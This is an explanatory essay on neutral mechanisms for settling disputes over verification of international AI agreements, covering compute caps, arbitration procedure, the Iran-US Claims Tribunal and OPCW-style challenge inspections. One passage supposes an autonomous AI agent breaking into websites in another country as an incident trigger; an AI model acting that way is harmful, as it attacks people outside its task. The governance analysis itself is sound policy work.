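# Neutral mechanisms for resolving disputes over verification of AI agreements

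## What a verification dispute is and how it gets stuck

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between states about how they will build or use AI systems. A state might promise not to build models above a certain size, or to test each model before release. Verification is the work of finding out whether the other parties keep their promises. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define it as the ability to detect non-compliance. They want detection to be early enough that the violator has not yet gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that a violation would very probably come to light. Verification matters to them because governments are more likely to sign rules they can check.

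A verification dispute is a disagreement over whether an inspection may take place, who carries it out, what it found or what follows from it. It deadlocks when neither side gives way and the agreement contains no procedure for continuing without both sides' consent. A neutral mechanism is a procedure that brings in a person or body belonging to neither side to take the step the parties cannot take together.

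### What there is to check

Many proposals for AI agreements limit computation, because chips and electricity are easier to measure than ideas. Developers produce a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is a separate activity, though it uses much the same equipment. Both usually happen in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and their power supply and cooling.

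The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP, for "floating-point operations"). Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. A computing limit can apply to a run's total operations or to a data centre's capacity in operations per second. An inspector can estimate capacity by counting the chips in a building on a single day, but checking a total requires a record of what the chips did over weeks or months.

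Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to verify compliance with AI agreements and sort them by whose cooperation they require. States can use satellites, customs records, informants and measurements of power consumption without the suspect's consent, and arms controllers call such methods national technical means. Visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the suspect to grant access. Chips that report their location or use require an agreement on how manufacturers build them. This is a problem in a dispute because the methods a state can use alone give the least precise results.

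### States A and B

In a hypothetical dispute, states A and B have agreed to cap every training run at 10²⁶ operations. A observes a data centre in B that draws full power day and night, and suspects a training run above the cap. B says the site is serving users and refuses a visit.

The power reading settles little, as an example with invented but realistic numbers shows. Suppose the site holds 100,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, so a single training run would reach the cap after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A is therefore right that the site could break the agreement within a month. But the same chips can also draw close to full power when they serve users at full load. Demand from users tends to fall at night, which gives A's suspicion some basis. B can answer that its users live in many time zones, or that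 it fills the quiet hours with queued jobs.

Better instruments would help A only up to a point. Wasil and colleagues think an analyst could use a good energy measurement to make a reasonable estimate of how many operations a site has completed, though they warn that coarse readings may catch only large violations. Even a perfect estimate would give A only the total for the building. The cap applies only to operations that belong to one training run, and A cannot learn from outside what the operations were for.

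### Four places to get stuck

The dispute between A and B involves four questions: whether anyone inspects the site, who does it, what the findings mean, and what follows from them. Wasil and colleagues distinguish only between verification (detecting a violation) and enforcement (responding to it). Separating the four questions is useful because a procedure that resolves one may not help resolve the others.

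A's request can fail before anyone discusses inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that visits may depend on the suspected state's permission. If the agreement only requires the parties to consult, B can consult and then decline. A stronger right to inspect will probably carry a condition, such as requiring A to show reasonable grounds, and the parties can then dispute whether A has met it. A may have obtained its power readings through espionage, one of the routes Wasil and colleagues list, and it will hesitate to explain how. B may refuse even if it is innocent, because the building could contain customers' data, military work, or the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a rival could copy and use). Since B has reasons to keep inspectors out whether or not it is guilty, A can infer little from the refusal alone.

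Now suppose B accepts a visit in principle. B will not want A's engineers, who would learn how B builds its systems, and A will not rely on a report by B's officials. Specialists from other countries could make the visit, but many of the people able to read the records of a large training run will have worked for AI companies in A or B, and some of their governments will depend on one of the two for chips. If each side can reject as many names as it likes, there may be nobody left. In the example a run reaches the cap in 29 days, so B gains from a two-month argument over names if it is cheating, and loses only some goodwill if it is not.

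Once inside, inspectors could match the chips' identifiers against a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and examine the records of large training runs. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need such logs to detect an unauthorised run, and note that the advanced chips already in circulation lack built-in mechanisms for keeping them. They also list doctored logs and hidden hardware among the ways to cheat an inspection. An inspection may therefore produce only a partial record. If a tenth of the chips have no logs, A will call this concealment and B will blame a routine fault.

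The parties can also agree on every fact and still disagree about what the agreement means. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model generates many trial answers, and the developer adjusts the model based on their scores. The chips do much the same work to generate these answers as to answer users. Unless the agreement specifies whether those operations count towards the cap, two honest inspectors could read the same log and reach opposite conclusions about B's compliance. More access would not help them, because they need an authoritative interpretation of the rule.

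How to respond to a violation is a separate question. Wasil and colleagues want proportionate responses, with a milder one for small-scale chip smuggling than for an illegal training run. Many cases will fall between those two. Suppose inspectors find a run 5% above the cap, and B calls the excess a measuring error. A demands that B delete the model, but B offers more frequent reports instead. Many agreements would send this dispute to a joint commission, a body of officials from the parties. Such commissions usually decide by consensus, so B could veto its own penalty. A could then withdraw or start its own run above the cap, which B would call the first proven breach.

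These deadlocks reinforce one another. If B expects a harsh penalty for a small excess, it has a reason to fight the visit, and if it expects A to control how the logs are interpreted, it has a reason to fight over the inspectors. Drafters can weaken this link with a default rule, which sets what happens if a party or body misses a deadline. For example, an unanswered request could count as consent after ten days. Someone must still decide whether the ten days have passed and whether the request was proper.

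### What an outsider can do

An outsider can choose the people, carry out the inspection or judge the result. These jobs are easy to confuse because one organisation may do all three, but they require different qualities and expose the parties to different risks.

A neutral designator, called an "appointing authority" in arbitration rules, chooses who will inspect or judge when the parties cannot agree. It must be acceptable to both sides before a dispute starts and must act when either side asks, but it doesn't need to understand chips. An inspector needs technical skill and sees at least some of B's secrets. Managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors check a site while its owner shields unrelated secrets, can reduce that exposure. Wasil and colleagues sketch a version for AI in which inspectors would see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to learn exactly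 what tasks the chips perform. A judge may never visit the site, but B gives the judge control over how the agreement is interpreted and perhaps over the consequences. Many governments will find that control harder to give up than access to a site.

Forms of outside help also differ in how far they bind the parties. In mediation, a third party helps A and B to talk and may suggest terms, but either of them can walk away. A mediator might propose that B release two weeks of logs in return for A's silence in public. In fact-finding, outside experts report on what happened and leave the parties to decide how to respond. The experts could report that the site completed 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations in one run, and A and B would still have to agree on what to do about it. In arbitration, a panel set up for that one dispute, under rules the parties accepted beforehand, gives a binding decision, which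 means that both parties have a legal duty to comply. The panel has no police force to enforce its decision, so a state that loses can still defy it, but that state would then be openly in breach of its duty.

Experts disagree over how many of the jobs states should hand to outsiders. Supporters of arbitration would let a neutral designator appoint the panel and let the panel decide. Others prefer a permanent inspectorate, a standing international organisation with its own inspectors. Advocates of reciprocal inspection would have each party's officials inspect the other and a joint commission handle disputes, without a neutral party. Others hope to build chips and cryptographic methods that prove compliance, which would leave less to judge. Sceptics expect great powers to refuse any outside judge on a matter this close to their security.

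### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China have no agreement like the cap between A and B, only talks and a planned hotline. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was to take place by November, and the two countries also agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that both governments had confirmed the channel. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* that the White House gave no starting date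 and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

Specialists who spoke to the broadcaster VOA before the November meeting expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. His example of a trigger was an autonomous AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Even a hotline could therefore lead to a familiar dispute, in which one government insists that an event crossed the threshold and the other denies it.

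US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. The US and China would share good practices for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which drew on CNBC's reporting.

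Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Their positions are less opposed than they sound, since Trump rejected global rules and Xi asked for coordination between two governments, but neither proposed any form of verification.

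Accounts of what the US and Chinese leaders agreed vary. BigGo Finance (2026), in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, reported agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That claim deserves little weight, because fuller accounts do not support it. EconoTimes (2026), in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, noted that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, found no major breakthrough and noted that Washington had yet to publish its own account.

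The most definite commitment came a day later, when Bessent said that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is at least a rule that a state could break, but compliance would be very hard to check because a breach would happen inside a military command. Bessent mentioned no way of checking it.

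None of these accounts contains a provision for inspection, a neutral designator or a procedure for settling disputes. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two sides should constructively manage disagreements they cannot resolve at once, but he named no body to do this, and Bloomberg interpreted the remark as a reference to the new American restrictions on chip exports. The closest thing to a joint commission is the government-to-government Board of Trade, which has worked out tariff cuts by consensus. If A and B had only the arrangements that Washington and Beijing have, A could raise the data centre in a dialogue meeting, B could repeat that the site serves users, and the exchange would end there. A might also be unable to use the incident channel, because a suspected breach of a training cap is not obviously an "incident".

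Wasil and colleagues left to future work how a verification agency should divide decision-making power among states and how it should handle disputes over non-compliance. They suggested drawing lessons from the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties. Little has been published since on settling disputes over AI agreements in particular, apart from a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Most of the evidence on breaking such deadlocks comes from arms control, commercial and interstate arbitration, and auditing. Applying it to data centres is an inference that could fail wherever training runs differ from missiles or contracts.

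## The case for arbitration with a neutral appointing authority

States that could not agree on a judge during a dispute may be able to agree beforehand on who will choose one. When A and B sign their agreement, neither knows which will later accuse the other, so both have a reason to want a fair chooser. Once A has seen the power readings, that reason is gone, and B will distrust anyone A suggests. This argument comes from commercial and interstate arbitration, not from work on AI.

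The arrangement requires little trust. A only has to believe that the appointing authority will not favour B and that the procedure will continue if B stops cooperating, even if A doubts B's honesty and expects B to choose a biased arbitrator. Whether the procedure continues depends on how the arbitration clause is drafted. A clause that sends disputes to "a mutually acceptable arbitrator" fails if either side rejects every candidate. Modern arbitration rules avoid this by setting a deadline for each decision that requires the parties' agreement and naming someone to act if they miss it.

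### The Permanent Court of Arbitration

The appointing authority is often the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague with 126 member states. The PCA consists of a secretariat, a registry and a list of senior jurists whom states can appoint as arbitrators. Despite its name, it is neither a court nor a tribunal, as Veeder (2020) explains in *Inter-State Arbitration*.

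Its odd form came from a compromise at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Friedrich Martens, the Russian foreign ministry's legal adviser, proposed that states accept arbitration in advance for a limited range of disputes, such as claims for damages and disagreements over postal treaties. He left out disputes over a state's vital interests or honour, because he thought no government would promise in advance to obey a panel on these. Germany rejected even this limited version, so the conference created a system of arbitration that states had no duty to use. Germany rejected limited compulsory arbitration again in 1907.

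A cap on training runs would probably fall within Martens's exceptions. Supporters of arbitration can reply with the *Alabama* case, in which the United States and Britain submitted a dispute over British conduct during the American Civil War to five arbitrators, three of them impartial. Veeder credits the 1872 award with removing a real risk of war over a matter of honour for both sides. But the two governments agreed to arbitrate after the dispute had arisen, when each could see how much it stood to lose. A and B would have to agree before any dispute arose, without knowing how much they stood to lose.

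### From notice to panel

The most widely copied procedure for setting up a panel comes from the Arbitration Rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). The UN General Assembly adopted the rules in 1976, mainly for commercial disputes, and UNCITRAL revised them in 2010 and 2013. The steps below follow the text in UNCITRAL (2014).

A starts by sending B a notice of arbitration describing the claim and the remedy A wants. The case begins on the day B receives it. B has 30 days to respond, but the panel can be formed without waiting for the response. Once formed, the panel decides any dispute over whether the notice was adequate. If the parties haven't agreed within those 30 days to have a single arbitrator, there will be three.

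Each side appoints one arbitrator. If one side names its arbitrator and the other has not done so within 30 days of learning of that choice, the first side can ask the appointing authority to name the second arbitrator. The two arbitrators then have 30 days to choose a third, who presides. If they cannot agree, the appointing authority chooses. Panels decide by majority, so the presiding arbitrator decides the case when the other two each favour the side that appointed them.

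This process requires an appointing authority to choose the arbitrators. A and B can name one in their agreement. If they have not, either can propose a person or institution and, if they do not agree within 30 days, ask the Secretary-General of the PCA to designate one. If the appointing authority refuses to act or fails to make an appointment within 30 days, the Secretary-General can designate a substitute. The authority must look for someone independent and impartial, and consider whether a national of a third country would be better.

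To choose a presiding or sole arbitrator, the authority normally uses the list procedure. It sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side has 15 days to strike out the names it objects to, number the rest in order of preference and return the list. The authority then appoints someone neither side struck out, following the two sides' rankings.

Suppose the list contains five people, P, Q, R, S and T. A strikes P and ranks the others Q, S, R, T. B strikes Q and ranks the others P, S, T, R. That leaves R, S and T, and both sides prefer S to the other two, so S presides. S was nobody's first choice, but neither side has to accept a person it struck. If A and B between them strike every name, for whatever reason, the authority appoints whomever it thinks fit, so B cannot block the appointment by rejecting everyone. Ignoring the list does not help B either, because the authority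 would then work from A's list alone.

Either side can challenge an arbitrator if circumstances raise "justifiable doubts" about that person's impartiality or independence. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the appointment or of the circumstances. If the other side does not agree and the arbitrator does not step down, the challenger has 30 days from the date of its challenge to ask the appointing authority to decide. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules*, a guide to the PCA's practice, the Secretary-General may consult a committee of three before deciding a challenge, and most of its members must come from countries other than the parties'. B can't remove an arbitrator merely by objecting, but it can delay the case. About 45 days may pass before the authority receives the question, and the Rules require an answer only within "a reasonable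 time".

### Rules written for states

The Permanent Court of Arbitration adapted this procedure for governments in its *Optional Rules for Arbitrating Disputes Between Two States*, which took effect in 1992. The introduction calls the Secretary-General's power to designate an appointing authority "a failsafe mechanism to prevent frustration of the arbitration". A state sends its notice through diplomatic channels, and the panel can have one, three or five members. Governments get more time than companies. The two arbitrators have 60 days to agree on a presiding arbitrator, the appointing authority has 60 days for each appointment, and the parties have 30 days to return a list or challenge an arbitrator.

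The 1992 rules also let the remaining arbitrators continue and decide the case if one member stays away. The UNCITRAL Rules allow this only after the hearings have closed and with the appointing authority's permission. Without the 1992 provision, B's appointee in particular might be able to halt a case that B was about to lose.

States can instead use a newer set, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Arbitration Rules* (2024). The rules date from 2012, and the PCA added optional protocols in 2024. They make the PCA's Secretary-General the appointing authority, so the parties don't have to designate one. They also allow the panel to visit a site after consulting the parties. Private companies can take part if they have agreed to, which could be useful where the data centre in dispute belongs to a company rather than to B's government.

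### A calendar for A and B

This calendar estimates how long A would wait for a panel if B did nothing. It assumes that their agreement provides for three arbitrators but names no appointing authority. A names its arbitrator in the notice, proposes an authority there if the rules call for it, and takes every step on the first possible day. The other participants meet their deadlines but use all the time allowed. Neither set of rules gives the Secretary-General a deadline for designating an authority, so the calendar assumes ten days.

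| Step | UNCITRAL Rules | PCA rules for two states (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| B receives A's notice | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| B has named nobody, and A turns to the Secretary-General | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| The Secretary-General designates an appointing authority | Day 40 | Day 40 |
| The authority names B's arbitrator | Day 70 | Day 100 |
| The two arbitrators run out of time to choose a third | Day 100 | Day 160 |
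| The authority names the presiding arbitrator, and the panel exists | Day 130 | Day 220 |

A gets its panel without B's help, as intended. But in the example a training run reaches the cap in 29 days, so B could complete four runs before the UNCITRAL panel existed and seven before the two-state panel did. Naming an authority in their agreement would save A and B only the ten days. These waits are closer to upper limits than forecasts, because two arbitrators who wanted to move fast could agree on a third within a week. The panel would still need months to hear the case, since it can give each side up to 45 days for each written statement and can extend that.

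Parties can choose a faster procedure in advance. The PCA's protocol on expedited procedure halves every time limit and sends the case to a single arbitrator. If A proposed a name in its notice and B ignored it, A could turn to the Secretary-General on day 15, and the deadline for returning a list would fall about a week later. The expedited rules that UNCITRAL added in 2021 are similar and give the parties 15 days to agree on a single arbitrator. Both give the arbitrator six months to decide the case, though this can be extended.

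Only the PCA's protocol on emergency measures is quick enough to affect a run in progress. Under it, A can ask for an emergency arbitrator the day it sends its notice. The Secretary-General normally appoints one within two business days, and the arbitrator must decide within 14 days of appointment, barring exceptional circumstances. A could therefore have a binding order by about day 18. If A noticed the run in its first week and filed at once, the order would arrive before B reached the cap.

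A could obtain only modest relief by then. To make B stop its chips, A would have to show that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, that this harm would substantially outweigh the harm to B, and that A had a reasonable chance of winning the case. B would point to the users who would lose their service. An order to preserve evidence is easier to get, because the emergency arbitrator can relax those tests. B would then have a legal duty to keep the chips' activity logs until a panel could examine them. Even without an order to stop the chips, this would be valuable to A, because a violator can make a dispute unresolvable by deleting logs.

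### What the panel could settle

A full panel can address each of the four points on which A and B can deadlock. It can decide whether the agreement gives A a right to an inspection. It can appoint its own independent experts, which avoids the dispute over whose engineers enter the building. It can interpret the agreement, for instance by deciding whether the trial answers that a model generates in reinforcement learning count towards the cap. Its award binds both sides, so it can also settle what B must do about a run 5% over the limit.

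If B does not respond, the panel can proceed without B and decide on the evidence it has, but it may not treat the silence as an admission. A still has the burden of proof, and A's evidence consists of power readings that are consistent with either side's account. An agreement could shift that burden by requiring a party that refuses a properly ordered visit to prove its own compliance. This would take one extra clause, because parties may modify the standard rules as they like.

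Another standard provision is poorly suited to AI agreements. It lets each party examine any document that the panel's expert relied on in a report. This is basic fairness in a contract dispute, but if the expert inspected B's data centre, A could obtain the logs of an unreleased model. A and B would need to add managed access to the rules, perhaps by letting the expert read the logs on site and report only the number of operations. A would then have to accept a finding that it could not fully check.

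The appointing authority might be useful even without a panel. A and B could use the list procedure to choose inspectors, with two days for each step instead of 15 or 30. The PCA's two-day target for emergency arbitrators shows that an institution is willing to work that quickly, though people who can read a training log are harder to find than lawyers.

### The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal

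The United States and Iran provide the best evidence that enemies can use such a system. On 19 January 1981, with Algeria as intermediary, they concluded the Algiers Accords. Iran agreed to release 52 American hostages, and the United States agreed to unfreeze Iranian assets. The Accords also set up a tribunal in The Hague to hear claims by each country's nationals against the other government, as well as certain disputes between the two governments.

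The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has nine judges. Each government appoints three, and the other three come from third countries. Most cases went to chambers of three, with one judge from each group. If the six party-appointed judges cannot agree on a third-country judge, either government can ask an outside appointing authority to choose one. One of the early third-country judges was appointed this way. The Tribunal worked under a modified version of the UNCITRAL Rules, which it issued as its *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (1983).

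The third-country judges mattered a great deal. *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* cites a former assistant to one of the American judges, who wrote that in eighteen years no Iranian judge had voted to deny an Iranian claim. This American account may be biased, but Iran also recognized that the third-country judges held the power, and its own judges wrote of "so-called 'neutral' arbitrators" in their dissents.

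Iran's main early target was Nils Mangård, a third-country judge whom it accused of lacking neutrality. It claimed it could disqualify him on its own authority. The Tribunal took up that claim on 15 January 1982 in *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982), and the appointing authority ruled on it on 5 March in a second decision, also reported as *Re Judge N. Mangård*. Mangård kept his seat. On 3 September 1984, two of the Iranian judges assaulted him on the steps of the Tribunal. Work almost stopped for several months, until Iran replaced both men.

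Both sides continued to bring challenges for decades. In 2010 the appointing authority ruled on an Iranian challenge to two third-country judges and an American challenge to an Iranian judge, according to the table of contents in Caplan, in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*. Charles Brower, an American judge whom Iran also challenged, thought Iran brought its challenges because it kept losing. Even if he was right, this counts in the system's favor, because a government that had lost faith in the outcome took its grievances to a neutral decision-maker instead of walking out.

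The two governments also set aside $1 billion from Iranian assets in the United States to pay the Tribunal's awards to American claimants, so winners did not have to collect from Iran directly. Iran had to refill the fund whenever it dropped below $500 million. From the 1990s it failed to do so, and the Tribunal heard further cases about that failure.

Claimants filed more than 3,800 claims, about 2,800 of them for less than $250,000. Many were settled, including most of the small ones through a lump sum in 1990. By 1998 American claimants had won about $2.14 billion, of which only $495 million came from contested awards. Iran won around $1 billion in claims and counterclaims. By late 2018 only a few cases remained, all between the two governments. The Tribunal, which some of the judges and parties had expected to finish in three years, was still deciding such cases in March 2020, when Brower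 (2020), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Charles N. Brower*, dissented from part of an award.

The introduction to the PCA's 1992 rules cites experience "since 1981" as a sign that the UNCITRAL Rules work fairly and effectively between states. The PCA has an interest in saying so, but the record largely supports it for claims about money. The record is weaker for disputes like the one between A and B. *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* counts 68 decisions in cases between the governments or on the meaning of the Accords, of which Iran lost 49. Iran stayed in the tribunal, but these cases also took the longest.

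### What made it work, and what an AI agreement would lack

The appointing authority kept the Tribunal supplied with judges whom neither side could remove at will. This arrangement would be the easiest to carry over to an AI agreement because it depends on the rules, not on the subject of the dispute. Several other conditions also helped the Tribunal, but A and B would have fewer of them.

The Tribunal was part of a bargain in which Iran held the hostages, the United States held Iran's money, and each badly wanted what the other had. Part of that money then stayed behind as security. An AI agreement has no natural equivalent, since an award ordering B to delete a model depends on B to carry it out and on A to believe that no copy survives. A and B could create some security, for example by each depositing money in a third country and letting the panel pay it to the winner. But even the largest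 realistic deposit may be too small for a state that believes a model will give it a decisive advantage.

The United States and Iran could accept the outcomes of their disputes more easily than A and B could. Most of the disputes concerned past events and sums of money, which the parties could divide in a settlement. There were also hundreds of them, so neither government staked its security on any one result. Counting decisions of all kinds, some 370 at least partly favored the American side and 210 favored Iran. A and B might have one serious dispute in five years, about something secret and still going on, and it is hard to compromise on whether to inspect a building.

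The Tribunal could also tolerate delays. The halt after the assault on Mangård delayed payment to claimants, but they could collect interest on what they were owed. A four-month halt in the dispute between A and B would give B time for four more runs at the cap.

The Tribunal is good evidence that hostile governments will keep using a neutral appointing authority when money is at stake and they can wait years for a decision. The most similar AI disputes are probably those that remain after an emergency has passed, over what a log shows, how to count operations or what compensation is due. Stopping a run in progress would require the emergency procedure, and the Tribunal's history offers little evidence of how a rival would respond to an emergency order that affected its security.

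### Appointing authorities in AI proposals

No proposal for an AI agreement appears to name an appointing authority. The nearest development is at the PCA, which asked a group of 17 jurists to review its future. *Interim Report of the Expert Group on the Future Development*, by the group's co-chairs, Kaufmann-Kohler and Bethlehem (2025), lists topics under study. These include the PCA's role as appointing authority, its emergency arbitration, possible standing rosters of arbitrators in specialist fields such as AI, and whether the PCA should take on "emerging disputes in the field of artificial intelligence". The co-chairs made no recommendations on these topics and did not mention verification or limits on training. They expected to submit a final report around September or October 2026.

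The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) already keeps specialised panels of arbitrators and experts for space and environmental disputes, and in 2011 it issued its *Optional Rules for Arbitration of Disputes Relating to Outer Space Activities*. A similar panel for AI could list engineers alongside lawyers. A and B could name the PCA's Secretary-General as appointing authority in their agreement before such a panel exists, since the Secretary-General can also appoint people who are not on the PCA's panels, according to its *Appointing Authority* page.

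## The case for a permanent international inspectorate

An arbitration panel is formed only after a dispute begins, so A might wait months for one. A permanent inspectorate would already have its staff, equipment and rules of entry when A first looked at its power readings. Its director would choose the team, its employees would inspect the site, and a council of member governments would decide what the findings meant. B would also have admitted the inspectorate before, on visits that implied no suspicion, so admitting it again would be a smaller concession.

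The usual model for a permanent inspectorate is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its rules concern chemicals, so any account of how they would work for an AI agreement between A and B is an inference.

### Staff and council

The Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague. All parties sit in its Conference, which elects 41 of them to an Executive Council for two-year terms. The seats are divided by region, and some normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors.

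The Convention forbids inspectors to take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to influence them. The Director-General serves four years and can be reappointed only once, so the prospect of reappointment cannot influence a second term. The council is less independent, because its members are governments with allies and trading partners. Supporters of this model rely instead on the council's voting rule. Decisions of substance normally need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes out of 41, and few countries have that many reliable allies.

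Most inspections involve no accusation. The Secretariat picks among many ordinary chemical plants at random, weighting the choice by geography and by what it knows about each site. No plant receives more than two of these visits a year, and a country with 100 declared plants would receive at most eight in total. Random visits to data centres would likewise let inspectors check B without A having to accuse it.

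Inspectors at chemical plants see records only where they and the host government agree that this would help. Without the records, they can still examine the equipment and test for banned substances. At a data centre, the records are most of the evidence, so an AI agreement would have to oblige the host government to give inspectors access to them, while protecting any unrelated information the logs reveal.

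### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one party requests because it suspects another of a violation. Gade (2013), who was the OPCW's chief chemical weapons inspector for nearly a decade, calls it the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and an annex on verification set out the procedure, which an AI agreement between two parties could copy.

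Before filing a request, A can ask the Director-General whether a team is ready to leave. At hour zero, A sends its request to both the Director-General and the council. The request must include the information behind A's suspicion, which is a problem if that information came from spies. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection without waiting for the council's approval.

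The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote to stop it. Neither A nor B may take part. If both have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to stop it. A member that abstains or misses the meeting therefore helps A. This default in favour of inspection removes the first deadlock between A and B, over whether anyone visits the site.

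When state A requests an inspection of state B, B receives the request at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive in the country. The Director-General chooses the team from a list of inspectors designated for this work, and no member may be a national of A or B. A can ask to send an observer. B may refuse, but the final report will record the refusal.

If B proposes a different site boundary from the one in A's request, B and the team negotiate the final boundary after the team arrives. B must then give enough access to establish the facts relevant to A's concern. Under managed access, it may protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the Convention. If B offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the team on another way to show compliance.

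Managed access would also make a refusal more informative. If B can shield its secrets and still admit the team, it has fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

The short notice is less useful at a data centre than at a chemical plant, because twelve hours might be enough for B to stop a training run, copy the model to another site and erase the logs. An AI agreement would need a separate duty to preserve logs at all times, with an independent copy if possible.

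### From report to consequences

In its final report, the team presents its factual findings and assesses how much access and cooperation B gave. The report goes to every party to the Convention. The council then considers whether B broke the rules, whether the request was within the Convention's scope, and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. If A did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

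B has more protection during the review of the report. A and B are barred from the vote on stopping the inspection, but both have a right to take part in the review. Acting against B would normally take 28 votes, so 14 members could prevent it by voting no or abstaining. A would therefore find it much harder to get a decision against B than to get an inspection.

If the council finds a problem, it can ask B to correct it by a certain date. If B misses the date, the Conference can restrict or suspend B's rights under the Convention on the council's recommendation. In cases of serious damage, it can recommend that the parties take collective measures under international law. The Conference can't expel B, but B can withdraw on 90 days' notice by declaring that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

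The council must take particularly grave and urgent cases directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. If B were the United States or China, it would probably veto sanctions against itself.

### Slower ways to clear up a doubt

A could start with a question instead of an inspection. If it asks B directly, B must answer within ten days and explain how its answer resolves the concern. If A goes through the council, the council forwards the question within 24 hours, B has ten days to answer, and A receives the answer within another 24 hours. A first round through the council takes up to 12 days, about two-fifths of the 29 days that B would need to reach the cap.

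If A finds the answer inadequate, the council can press B for a fuller answer and have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. A can then demand a special session of the council, which may recommend a remedy. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or if A considers it urgent, A can request a special session of the Conference, which requires the support of a third of the members. The Convention encourages parties to try clarification first, but A keeps its right to a challenge inspection throughout.

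Disputes about what the rules mean can go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, if both sides agree, but B could decline. The council or the Conference can instead ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question without B's consent, provided the UN General Assembly has authorised such requests. The Court could advise whether the trial answers that a model generates in reinforcement learning count towards the cap. Its opinion would not be binding, but it would be harder to dismiss than A's own reading.

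### A draft written for AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adapted parts of this system to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of A and B's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

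An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It approves challenge inspections, sets policy and the budget, and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body tracks chips, monitors their use and can order a pause in a training run that shows worrying results. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

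A party with a concern notifies the other party, the council and the Director-General. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. According to the notes on the website for the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the Convention's ten days seemed too long because digital developments spread quickly, and even five may be too long.

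If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the council can look into it and call a challenge inspection. The accused must open the site within 24 hours of that call. Meanwhile, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These checks would catch chips being taken out by lorry, but not a model sent out over a data cable.

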